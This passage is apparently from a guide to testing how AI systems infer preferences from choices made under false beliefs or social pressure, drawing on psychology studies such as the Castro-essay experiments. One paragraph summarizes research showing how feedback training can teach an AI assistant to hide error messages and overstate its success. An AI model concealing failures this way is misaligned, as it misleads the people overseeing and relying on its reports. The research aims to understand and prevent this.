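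Being 75 percent sure is also different from being right 75 percent of the time. Maya's trouble with the foreign sign was the second kind, because she either read it correctly or swapped the soups, and acted on her reading either way. If a chooser who prefers oranges has a 75 percent chance of reading the box labels correctly and otherwise swaps them, she takes A with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The posterior is then 0.70, not 0.75. The right answer therefore depends on whether the chooser was fairly sure which box was which or found the labels hard to read.

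### Treating the misinformed as informed

The error from ignoring the chooser's beliefs grows with the amount of data. Suppose the chooser who is 75 percent sure of the reverse takes box A three times without ever finding out what is in it. The correct posterior falls to 0.04, while an observer who assumes she knows the contents reaches 0.999.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this error in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs. They use the same logit rule but replace each output's value with its expected value under the rater's belief. In their example, an AI assistant fails to install some software in two separate runs and hides the error message in one of them. The rater sees no error in that run, thinks the installation may have worked, and prefers it. A learner that assumes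 the rater saw everything concludes that hiding errors is good. Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training can produce systems that make their work look better than it is, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or do both.

Modeling the rater's beliefs helps, but it isn't always enough. In some cases, the comparisons then determine the values of all outcomes up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the system should do. In others, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the system gets. In the two-box example, someone who thinks each box is equally likely to hold either fruit could choose a thousand times, and the posterior would still be 0.50. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when a learner can recover the values if it has an accurate model of how raters form their beliefs, and then considers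 learners whose model is imprecise.

### When the observer does not know what the chooser knew

Observers often can't tell whether a chooser was informed. Suppose she is equally likely to have known or not known what was in the boxes. Someone who prefers oranges then takes A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, and someone who prefers apples takes it with probability 0.30. If she takes A, the posterior probability that she prefers oranges is 0.70, and the discount fraction is 0.5.

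The answer would be different if the chooser either knew the truth or was certain of the reverse. There would then be four combinations of preference and belief, each with a prior of 0.25.

| Preference | Belief | Chance of taking A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | Correct | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Oranges | Reversed | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Apples | Correct | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Apples | Reversed | 0.90 | 0.45 |

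The probability that she prefers oranges is still 0.50, and so is the probability that she knew what was in the boxes, but the observer has learned that the two are correlated. If it later turns out that she prefers oranges, the probability that she knew the contents rises to 0.90. The observer therefore has to infer preferences and beliefs jointly, because keeping only the two separate probabilities would lose all the information from her choice.

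Economists and AI researchers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices and the assumptions that researchers make to get a unique answer. In one study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, researchers assumed that quitting the story was worth exactly zero to a reader. A tester can supply the missing fact by describing in the test item what the chooser believed.

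A choice can also be evidence about whether the chooser was informed. If 80 percent of people prefer oranges, a person who knew the contents would probably have taken A, which holds the orange. Choosing A therefore raises the probability that she knew from 0.50 to 0.60, and choosing B lowers it to 0.34.

A run of choices is much more revealing than a single choice. *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* (Jern and Kemp, 2011) shows this with a simple game. A machine displays two different shapes out of three, and a player scores best by adding the third. A card over the machine hides both shapes, one of them or neither. A player who sees both always succeeds, a player who sees one succeeds half the time, and a player who sees neither succeeds a third of the time. If the three cards are equally likely at the start, the probability that the player saw both shapes is 1 / (1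 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.55 after one success and 0.86 after three in a row.

Fifteen students watched ten-round records of such games and rated how likely each card was after every round. Their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with this kind of calculation, but at 0.45 with a model that only ruled out impossible cards. The students evidently treated a lucky streak as stronger evidence of knowledge the longer it lasted, even though luck could always have explained it.

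### Not knowing what one likes

So far the chooser has known her own tastes, but *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) considers people who do not. Someone who buys an unfamiliar food knows what she is picking up, but not whether she will enjoy it. People can also be unaware of how much effort a choice will take. Someone who joins a committee without realizing how much work it involves, and then stops turning up, never had a settled wish to do that work.

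The arithmetic is the same as for the hard-to-read labels. Suppose someone who has never tried either fruit has a 75 percent chance of guessing correctly which one she will like better, and 90 percent of the time she takes the one she expects to like better. If she takes the orange, there is a 90 percent chance that she expected to like it better, but only a 70 percent chance that she will. "Did she want the orange?" and "Does she like oranges?" therefore have different right answers, and the wording of a test item has to make clear which question is meant.

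Four- and five-year-olds know that an ignorant chooser's preferences are less settled. When two puppets had picked the same fruit and one then switched, 15 of 16 children said the switcher was the one who had never tasted it. In the reverse task, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told children which puppet had said "Yuck!" and asked which had been ignorant. Twelve of 16 children chose that puppet, as did 12 of 16 in a replication.

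### Ignorance and temptation together

A detour or an odd choice may come from a false belief or from weakness of will. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for both. Each hypothetical chooser in it has utilities, beliefs about the world, a noise level and possibly a weakness for immediate rewards. A chooser with that weakness might divide the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. They would then prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow (which they value at $55), yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, which is unrelated to discounting evidence. *Naive* choosers do not foresee that they will change their minds, while *sophisticated* ones do and plan around it.

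The choosers walk around a small grid of streets to find lunch. One takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but ends up eating at a donut shop on the way. Another reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The first looks like a naive chooser giving in to temptation and the second like a sophisticated one avoiding it.

But suppose there is also a noodle shop, which is closed, and the person on the longer route may not have known that and was perhaps going for noodles. In the model, if he firmly believed the shop was open, his route fits best with a strong liking for noodles. If he did not firmly believe this, the route is equally likely however much he likes noodles. As with the boxes, what the observer can learn about his tastes depends on what he believed.

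In the first of three experiments comparing the model with people, Evans and colleagues told 120 participants that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips suggesting a preference for the cafe. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, participants (31 for one route and 40 for the other) didn't know what the walker believed or liked, and wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these into categories that the model could represent. For example, "he thought the noodle shop was open" became a belief with probability above 0.85 that it was open. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for people and the model, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it produces these routes only when the utilities fall in a narrow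 range.

In the third experiment, fifty people saw someone eat at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. They were then asked directly about the person's preferences. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of participants said the person did. A model that does not account for temptation infers a preference for donuts.

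The closeness of 54 and 59 is weaker support than it appears. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is a share of participants and the second is a probability. If every participant had believed that the cafe was 59 percent likely to be the favourite, all of them should have answered "cafe". The experiments are good evidence that people consider false beliefs when they explain a choice, but they can't establish how much people discount, because the participants didn't give probabilities. Evans and colleagues called for alternatives to human inferences as the standard for judging such algorithms.

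### Desires and beliefs from movement

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, collected graded ratings of both beliefs and desires. In their animations, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, one of which is hidden behind a building. In one scenario, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Although no Mexican truck appears, observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck.

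The model reaches this conclusion by the same steps as in the two-box example, but applies them to a whole walk. The simulated student sees what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses each step by its expected utility, which includes a small penalty for walking. The observer works backwards from the walk, comparing how likely many combinations of desires and initial beliefs were to produce it. Only a student who liked Mexican food best, and thought the truck was probably there, would be likely to make that walk and then turn back.

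Sixteen people watched the scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed was in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people learned a walker's preferences and had to work out from his path where three food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the walker already knew where everything was, one assumed that walking took no effort, and one used only cues from his movement, such as whether he moved towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human ratings on scenarios not used to fit the models.

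| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row is the most relevant to discounting. A student who knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building would have had no reason to go there and come back, so a model that assumes full knowledge can only treat the detour as a mistake. The model does badly on desires as well as beliefs, even though it was built to infer desires.

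The movement cues correlate with people's judgments about beliefs about as well as the full model does, but a model can correlate well and still be badly calibrated. Baker and colleagues describe the movement-cue model as "poorly calibrated" because its predictions cover too narrow a range and mostly fall into two clusters.

The 73 scenarios also fall into only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. When the data are averaged by type, the full model's correlations rise to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Within a type, its predictions for individual scenarios were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desires, with a partial correlation of 0.07, so for desires the experiment amounts to a test on seven situations. A tester who wants to measure graded discounting would do better to vary how much the chooser knew than to move the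 buildings.

Baker and colleagues also fitted the noise level to the participants' ratings, and the best-fitting value differed between the two experiments, so a tester should not use either value for a normative reference.

Later work extends the approach to other kinds of evidence. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a model that infers goals and beliefs together fits people's ratings of statements about someone's beliefs much better than simpler models do. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) repeats the food-truck inference using a single snapshot of the student partway through his walk. The model infers that he now knows the Lebanese truck is there and that his favourite is the Mexican one.

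## Computing the right amount when the chooser was under pressure

The posterior of 0.70 for Maya, who took the lentil soup her manager recommended, depended on invented figures for how many people follow such a recommendation. When options or information are missing, a choice model can calculate such figures from what was on offer and what the chooser believed. Pressure is harder to model because Maya had both soups in front of her, knew which was which, and could have refused. The right discount depends on how many people in her position would have refused, and the best-known experiment on the subject shows what happens when researchers assume that number.

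### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, had 51 psychology students at Duke University read a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and judge what its author really thought. The students believed the essay was another student's answer to a politics exam. Each saw one of three versions of the exam question, which told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to pick a side. They then predicted how the writer would respond to ten statements about Cuba, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

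| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer picked the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Readers only partly discounted the essays written on instruction. They still rated writers told to defend Castro 21.2 points more pro-Castro than writers told to attack him, compared with a gap of 42.2 points when writers chose their side. Jones and Harris did not ask what readers expected before they saw an essay, so the discount fraction can't be calculated for each side separately. But the missing baseline cancels out when the two sides are combined, and the average fraction is 1 − 21.2 / 42.2 = 0.50.

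Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a debating team's adviser assigned each debater's side. Some participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, which made no systematic difference to their ratings. In the other, participants heard a Northerner or a Southerner give a speech on racial segregation. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the debaters, 0.43 for the Northerner and 0.51 for the Southerner. Students at Carleton College in Minnesota have shown the same tendency for over 20 years in a classroom version about school vouchers.

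### Why it counted as an error

Jones and Harris concluded that readers infer more than is rational about a writer's attitude from an essay written on instruction. They thought the instruction was enough to explain the essay, so readers should have inferred nothing from it about the writer's attitude. Their experiment became the classic demonstration of the correspondence bias.

Under Bayes' rule, an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's attitude only if supporters and opponents of Castro were equally likely to write it. This is a strong assumption. In practice, it means that the instruction would have produced the essay whatever the writer believed. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) adds a second condition, that the side was assigned without regard to the writer's views. If a debating adviser gives the pro-Castro side to members who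 already lean that way, getting that side is itself evidence. Test items should therefore make clear how the person came to be under pressure.

Jones and Harris acknowledged that the writers could have refused, but thought it fair to assume that every reader would have written the essay if told to. Readers of the debate essays also rated the debater's freedom at only about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. But a little freedom is enough for some people to refuse, and those people would mostly oppose the assigned view. Jennings reports that Jones and three co-authors conceded in 1971 that the readers' inference is wrong only if everyone in the writer's situation would comply.

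Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by S. J. Sherman in which fewer than 70 percent of students agreed to write an essay supporting a controversial university policy.

### Adding pressure to preference

Walker and colleagues propose a model in which pressure and preference both affect the chance of acting:

log odds of acting = situation strength + disposition strength.

Disposition strength is how inclined someone is to act when left alone. A strength of 0 means a 50 percent chance of acting, +2 means 88 percent and −2 means 12 percent. Situation strength is how much the circumstances add to disposition strength, and it is negative when they discourage the act. For example, if 73 percent of museum visitors would donate unobserved and 92 percent would donate in front of an attendant, the attendant's presence has a situation strength of about 1.5.

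Suppose half of the possible essay writers favour Castro, with a disposition of +2, and half oppose him, with a disposition of −2. At a pressure of 2, a supporter has log odds of 4 and writes the essay with probability 0.98. An opponent has log odds of 0 and writes it with probability 0.50. The posterior probability that the writer is a supporter is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.50) = 0.66.

| Pressure to write for Castro | Neutral person writes it | Supporter writes it | Opponent writes it | Posterior that the writer is a supporter | Discount fraction |
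|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The posterior reaches 0.50 only in the limit of infinite pressure. At a pressure of 6, which 99.8 percent of neutral people would give in to, it is still 0.504. In practice, a tester can treat discounting as complete well before the limit, but not at the levels of compliance that Sherman found.

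The supporter's column hardly changes once there is any real pressure, because nearly all supporters would write the essay anyway. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on how many opponents comply. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the writer is a supporter is roughly 1 / (1 + the share of opponents who comply). If half of them comply, that gives 0.67, close to the exact 0.66. The invented figures for Maya's manager correspond to a pressure of about 1.8, and the result there depended mainly on the 42 percent of chicken-lovers who took the lentil.

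### The classic results

Walker and colleagues compared their model with four findings from the older literature, checking whether it reproduced the pattern of judgments rather than the exact numbers. They set the strength of an instruction to 2 in most cases, and assumed that attitudes follow a bell curve centred on neutral with a standard deviation of 2.5.

The model reproduces the Castro result. Its inferences from essays written on instruction are weaker than those from freely written essays, but still noticeable. The average attitude in the population makes little difference. An earlier version of the work, *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015), assumed that about 70 percent of people opposed Castro and produced the same pattern.

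The second finding comes from a 1971 study in which Jones and colleagues used a fake questionnaire to make an essay's author look conservative or liberal, then showed readers an essay on legalizing marijuana. When the essay fitted the author's apparent politics, readers inferred much the same attitude whether or not the author had picked the side, but when it did not fit, they gave it more weight if the author had picked the side. The model reproduces this pattern because an expected essay changes the observer's belief very little, even when the author picked the side.

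Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, found a similar difference with essays whose writers were told which side to take on seatbelts. After reading an essay for seatbelts, students raised their estimate that the writer favoured seatbelts only from 60 to 66.5 percent. After reading one against, they raised their estimate that the writer opposed seatbelts from 26 to 54 percent. A discounting test should therefore use behaviour that would be surprising without the pressure, since expected behaviour leaves little to discount.

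The third finding is that a weak essay can suggest that its writer opposes the assigned view. When a writer had to argue for legalization and did so feebly, readers in 1971 concluded that the writer was probably against it. To reproduce this, Walker and colleagues let essays vary in strength. If a neutral person told to argue for a view would write an essay stronger than 80 percent of possible essays, one stronger than only 60 percent suggests that the writer was holding back.

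The fourth finding comes from a 1982 study in which George Quattrone reversed the usual question. He told readers what an author thought about marijuana and asked how much pressure the author had been under to write the essay. Readers inferred some pressure even when the author's known attitude could account for the essay. If people simply overrated character and ignored circumstances, they should have inferred none. In the model, attitude and pressure are interchangeable causes, so an observer who knows one and sees the act should infer something about the other.

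These matches do not show that readers discounted by the right amount, and Walker and colleagues did not try to fit the amounts. Under their assumptions for the Castro experiment, the discount fraction works out to about 0.4, compared with the readers' 0.50.

They call a strength of 2 conservative because it would make 88 percent of neutral people comply, while only about 67 percent of Sherman's students did. But Sherman's students were writing against their own views, so they should be compared with opponents. At a strength of 2 and the same spread of attitudes, only about 52 percent of opponents would comply. Raising that to 67 percent takes a strength of about 2.9, which raises the discount fraction to about 0.55. The readers' 0.50 lies between the two estimates, so the correction does not damage the argument. It does show how much the estimate depends on the compliance rate, which nobody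 measured for the Castro essays.

Walker and colleagues also warn against defending people's judgments by assuming that observers underestimate the strength of situations, because that would restate the bias in terms of probability. Avoiding this requires measuring the strength of the situation separately from the judgments. Walker and Vul (2021), in *Blame the Player and the Game*, did so with a coin-tossing game. One group estimated how many people could land a coin in containers ranging from a shot glass to a paddling pool, and another judged a player's skill from a hit or a miss. The skill judgments changed gradually with the difficulty of the throw, roughly as the model implies. The difficulty figures were estimates rather than counts of real throws, and skill is not a preference, but a tester can use the same two-group design for pressure.

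### When the judgment is a rating

The basic version of this model covers acts that a person either performs or does not. Jennings offers a version for cases where both the essay and the attitude lie on a scale, here from −4 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly for). The expected essay lies between what the writer thinks and what somebody asked for:

expected essay = (1 − s) × writer's attitude + s × requested position.

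The strength s runs from 0, where writers say what they think, to 1, where they write whatever was requested. It is on a different scale from the situation strength in the log-odds model. With s at 0.5 and a request for an essay at 2, writers whose attitude is −2 will produce a neutral essay at 0 on average, and writers whose attitude is 2 will average 2.

To work backwards, suppose attitudes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, and both follow bell curves. If the essay's position is e and the requested position is p, the writer's expected attitude is

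4(1 − s)(e − sp) / (4(1 − s)² + 1).

The next table applies this to a request for an essay at 2. One writer delivers it at 2 and another delivers a weaker one at 1.

| Strength of the request (s) | Inferred attitude, essay at 2 | Inferred attitude, essay at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the essay that fully meets the request, the inference shrinks steadily to zero as the pressure gets stronger. For the weaker essay, it changes sign under strong pressure, because a supporter would have come closer to meeting the request. At a strength of 0.75, the right discount fraction for the weaker essay is (0.80 + 0.40) / 0.80 = 1.5. At a strength of 1, attitudes no longer affect essays, so a weak essay reflects only random variation.

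The debate experiment by Jones and Harris fits this pattern. Some debaters were told to argue one side but gave a speech that balanced both. Readers gave them an average score of 33 if they had been told to support Castro and about 40 if they had been told to oppose him. The reversal did not appear when Arthur Miller tried to replicate the 1971 marijuana result in 1974. Weak essays only led to milder inferences. Jennings points out that Miller's weak essays were less weak than those in the 1971 study, and that the model gives both results depending on how far the essay falls short of the request. A test item therefore has to specify how wholeheartedly the person complied, because "she took the lentil" and "she took a small spoonful of the lentil" have different right answers.

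Jennings could match the Castro ratings by setting the strength to 0.6 and assuming that few people supported Castro. In a poster, Jennings and Peng report a closer test in which 127 students read an essay written on a professor's instructions and judged the writer's attitude. The students also rated the essay's position and how far it went beyond or fell short of what the professor had asked for. Jennings and Peng used the students' own attitudes as the prior.

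| | Students' average judgment | Model at s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Essay against | −0.56 | −0.50 |
| Essay in favour | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Difference | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Jennings and Peng tried different strengths and kept the one that fitted. Adjusting one number can nearly always match one difference. The overall level of the two judgments is somewhat better evidence, since it also depends on the students' other answers. The value 0.75 describes how these students judged, not how strongly a professor's request affects what people write, so it does not belong in a normative reference.

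### Measuring compliance

Both models need a figure for the strength of the pressure, and the best source is a count of what people do under it. Sherman's experiment provides such a count and also shows how guesses go wrong. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) report in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* that 67 percent of students agreed when Sherman simply asked them to write an essay against their own view. When he first asked a second group to predict what they would do, only 29 percent said they would agree.

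In the example with dispositions of +2 and −2, 67 percent compliance among opponents gives a posterior of 0.60 and a discount fraction of 0.74. The predicted compliance of 29 percent gives a posterior of 0.77 and a discount fraction of 0.30. A tester who relied on the prediction would therefore conclude that a system discounting correctly was discounting too much.

Asking people to predict their behaviour can also spoil the measurement by changing what they do. When Sherman later made the real request to the students who had made predictions, 33 percent agreed, about half the rate in the other group. Compliance should therefore be measured in people who have not made predictions. These people should not later provide the human ratings either, so that the two references stay separate.

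The pressure estimate also depends on whose compliance the figure describes. If a tester mistook Sherman's 67 percent for the compliance of *neutral* people, the model would give a pressure of 0.7 instead of 2.7 and a posterior of 0.81 instead of 0.60. The tester should measure people's preferences beforehand, without revealing the purpose, and count compliance separately among those who would rather not comply. To set the dispositions, the tester also needs to count how often each group acts without pressure.

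Once the tester has counted how many opponents comply, the exact formula matters much less. The log-odds model assumes that pressure adds to everyone's log odds, but pressure might instead make some people comply whatever they think and leave the rest as free as before. If 67 percent of opponents comply, the posterior is 0.59 under this second model and 0.60 under the log-odds model.

### Using a band instead of a single answer

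Even a measured rate is uncertain. Sherman's 67 percent comes from only 21 students, according to Yamaguchi's *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (2007), a Japanese paper on how asking about intentions changes behaviour. That means 14 agreed, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 45 to 83 percent. In the log-odds model, a rate of 45 percent gives a posterior of 0.68 and a discount fraction of 0.52, while a rate of 83 percent gives a posterior of 0.55 and a discount fraction of 0.88.

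The normative reference should then be the band from 0.55 to 0.68. A system that answers 0.60 or 0.66 has made no demonstrable mistake. An answer of 0.85 is at least 0.17 too high, and an answer of 0.50 is at least 0.05 too low because it ignores evidence that the essay provides. Measuring the error from the nearest edge of the band allows only for uncertainty about the pressure.

Often nobody has measured the rate, such as how many people who prefer chicken choose the lentil dish when their manager recommends it. The simplest solution is to state a rate in the test item, such as 42 percent. The item then tests whether the system can use a stated rate, but not whether it can judge how strong ordinary pressures are. To test that judgment too, the tester has to leave out the rate and score the answer using a range of plausible values.

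Suppose the tester thinks that 20 to 80 percent of chicken-lovers might follow the recommendation. If nine in ten people take the soup they prefer when choosing freely, the band of acceptable answers runs from 0.55 to 0.83. This band is wide, but it still excludes the two systems that passed the test of direction by answering 0.85 or 0.50 in every constrained version. If the tester allowed any pressure from none to overwhelming, the band would run from 0.50 to 0.90 and hardly any answer could fail. The tester should therefore justify the limits, for example with compliance rates in similar situations, and register them before seeing the system's answers.

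Checking each item against its own band can also fail to catch a system that gives the same answer however strong the pressure is. Suppose the manager mentions that she likes the lentil in one version, recommends it in another, and in a third says she will be offended if Maya has anything else. The three bands may overlap so much that a system answering 0.70 every time passes all three. But the pressure clearly increases from one version to the next, even if its strength in each is uncertain, so the right answers must fall. The tester should therefore also check that the system's answers fall as the pressure increases.

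## Collecting human ratings as a distribution

The human reference for each case is the whole spread of raters' answers, whereas a choice model gives a single answer. Before collecting ratings, the tester has to decide what kind of answer to ask for, which raters see which versions of a case, whether to ask about the preference before showing any behaviour, and whether to ask raters how confident they are.

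### Ranking, comparing or rating

The ranking experiment by Jern and colleagues is the fullest example of the first format. In it, 85 students judged 47 choices, each shown on its own card. The choices were between bags of candy for 43 students and between sets of electric shocks for the other 42. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each one suggested a liking for candy X, or a tolerance for shock X, and could give several cards the same rank. Jern and colleagues dropped five students with outlying rankings and averaged the remaining rankings.

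The model's correlation with the students' average ranking was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. The correlation for shocks rose to 0.93 when the model used the probability that X was the most tolerable shock instead of X's mean utility. The students also agreed less with one another about shocks. On average, an individual's ranking correlated with the average ranking at 0.90 for candies and 0.76 for shocks.

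Ranking spares raters from putting a number on their belief, but it loses the size of the differences. Taking X over A had an average rank of 30.5, taking X over both A and B in separate bags had 37.7, and taking X over a single bag of four other candies had 44.4. The two steps are about equal in rank, at 7.2 and 6.7 places, but in the model's mean utility the second is about three times the first (0.85 against 0.27). The students may also have thought the second step was larger, but ranks can't show this because the distance between two cards depends on how many other cards fall between them. A discount fraction calculated from ranks would change if the tester added cards to the set.

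In a paired comparison, the rater sees two choices and judges which is stronger evidence. Newtson used this format to test his two rules. His participants read about two people who had each chosen between babysitting for a professor, going to the beach with fraternity brothers and filling in for a friend at the library. They judged which person was more ingratiating. Jern and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 160 people, using choices of candy. Each participant saw one pair of choices and rated on an eight-point scale whether Lee or Rachel was the bigger fan of candy X. The scale had no midpoint, so participants couldn't rate the choices as equal. The next experiment used a seven-point scale to allow ties.

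Paired comparisons are good at detecting small differences, but a 6 on such a scale doesn't correspond to a particular probability. In the third format, raters answer questions like "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Maya prefers lentil soup to chicken soup?" The answer is on the same scale as the posterior, so it can go straight into the discount fraction. But some people avoid the ends of the scale and others hardly use the middle. This format is still the best of the three for measuring graded discounting, because the other two don't give the size of each judgment.

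### Direction takes few raters, size takes many

In the replication of Newtson's experiment, the average rating was in the direction the model predicted in all eight comparisons, with only 20 raters for each. That includes the comparison of Lee and Rachel, for which Newtson's rules gave no clear prediction. The model also predicted that some differences would be larger than others, but when Jern and colleagues tested all 28 pairs of conditions and corrected for the number of tests, none differed significantly. They concluded that neither their data nor Newtson's could show which effects were larger.

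Suppose the true average ratings for Maya are 90 after the free choice, 70 when her manager recommends the lentil and 50 at baseline. A different group of people rates each version, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Goal | Raters needed per version |
|---|---|
| Show that 70 is below 90 | about 16 |
| Estimate the discount fraction to within 0.1 | about 144 |
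| Show that 66 is below 70 | about 390 |

The first and last rows give an 80 percent chance of a significant result, and the middle row refers to a 95 percent confidence interval. With 16 raters per version, the tester would probably show that people discount, but the interval for the discount fraction would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The last row compares the calculated answers for the manager and the foreign sign, the kind of difference a test of graded discounting has to detect.

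These numbers are for a single case. If the tester wants only the average discount over 50 cases, errors partly cancel and each case needs fewer raters. The errors cancel less than they would if they were independent, because a rater who gives high ratings on one case tends to do so on others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters per item are needed for a reproducible comparison between AI systems. When the analysis accounted for raters' habits across items, the best number for one dataset rose from 40 to 100.

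### The same raters or different ones

When the same people judge both versions, many of these habits cancel out. Someone who rates everything 10 points too high does so both times, so the difference is unaffected. If each person's two answers correlate at 0.5, about 200 people are enough to tell 70 from 66, compared with about 780 when each version has its own raters. Jern and colleagues also used the same raters throughout their third experiment, where 30 people judged all eight pairs.

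The disadvantage is that seeing both versions of Maya's lunch gives raters a hint. A reasonable compromise is to give each rater many cases but only one version of each. One group sees Maya's free choice, someone else's constrained choice and a third person's baseline, and the other groups see the same cases with the versions rotated. Raters' personal habits then largely average out over the cases.

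Measuring the baseline requires a separate question. Before raters learn which soup Maya took, they read that her canteen serves lentil and chicken soup and say how likely she is to prefer lentil. Assuming that they would answer 50 is risky because the discount fraction depends on the baseline. If the ratings are 90 after the free choice and 70 after the pressured choice, the fraction is 0.50 with a baseline of 50 but 0.67 with a baseline of 60.

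Baselines can also differ between groups of raters. In *Reexamination of the cultural differences in attribution process*, Toyama had Japanese and American adults infer a writer's attitude from an essay in an online experiment. The two groups showed very similar patterns, but they placed the writer's attitude at different points on the scale, consistent with a real difference between the average attitudes in the two samples. Without baselines, a tester could mistake a difference in what people expect for a difference in how much they discount.

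In the same experiment, both groups showed the correspondence bias under the usual procedure, but not when the researchers reminded them of the constraint before they judged the writer. Asking raters "How free was Maya to refuse?" before the main question could therefore change their answer to the main question. The question about freedom should come last, and a system under test should get no reminder that the raters did not get.

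### Disagreement is different from uncertainty

Two raters can answer 50 for different reasons. One may be certain that anybody would have followed the manager's advice, so Maya's choice is no evidence of what she prefers. The other may not know how much pressure a recommendation like that creates. Asking raters separately how confident they are can distinguish these cases.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, collected ratings in this way for 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. The 117 participants answered with sliders from 0 to 100 and reported their confidence on a second slider. Each question has one official answer, and people agreed with it 69.7 percent of the time, averaged over the nine benchmarks. Agreement ranged from 45 percent on whether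 a remark was supportive to 88 percent on simple ethical questions. The official label for the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but the average rating was 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, with a standard deviation of 21.6.

Many answers fell in the middle of the scale, and people often gave them with high confidence. This matters for discounting, where the right answer is often in the middle. Someone who answers 70 may be guessing if they are unsure, but if they are confident, they may mean that the choice is weak evidence.

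Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for tests of whether AI systems judge as people do:

- Use answers from real people as the standard, and collect enough of them.
- Compare the system with the whole distribution of answers.
- Let each rater give graded answers and express uncertainty.
- Base the tasks on psychological theory about the ability in question.
- Make the tasks rich and natural, and keep the ambiguous ones.

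Their own data don't include enough answers to follow the second recommendation on some benchmarks. One benchmark averaged 22 people per question, but another averaged only 4, which is too few to show the shape of a distribution.

The shape of the distribution matters because the average may not match any rater's view. Suppose half the raters think Maya would never let a manager choose her lunch and answer 0.9, while the other half think everyone would give in and answer 0.5. The average is 0.7, which no rater believes but which equals the calculated answer for that case. The raters as a group therefore appear to discount by the right amount, even though those who answered 0.5 discount completely and those who answered 0.9 don't discount at all. Reporting the standard deviation of 0.2 doesn't reveal the problem, because a single cluster of answers around 0.7 could have the same one. The tester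 should therefore keep and publish every individual rating, which also allows the distance between the human distribution and the system's to be measured.

Ying and colleagues compare this kind of split to The Dress, a photograph of a dress whose colours people see differently. Averaging everyone's answers makes viewers look very uncertain about the colours, though each viewer is quite sure. The researchers found similar patterns in some questions about irony and fantasy, where raters were confident but their ratings clustered at both ends of the scale.

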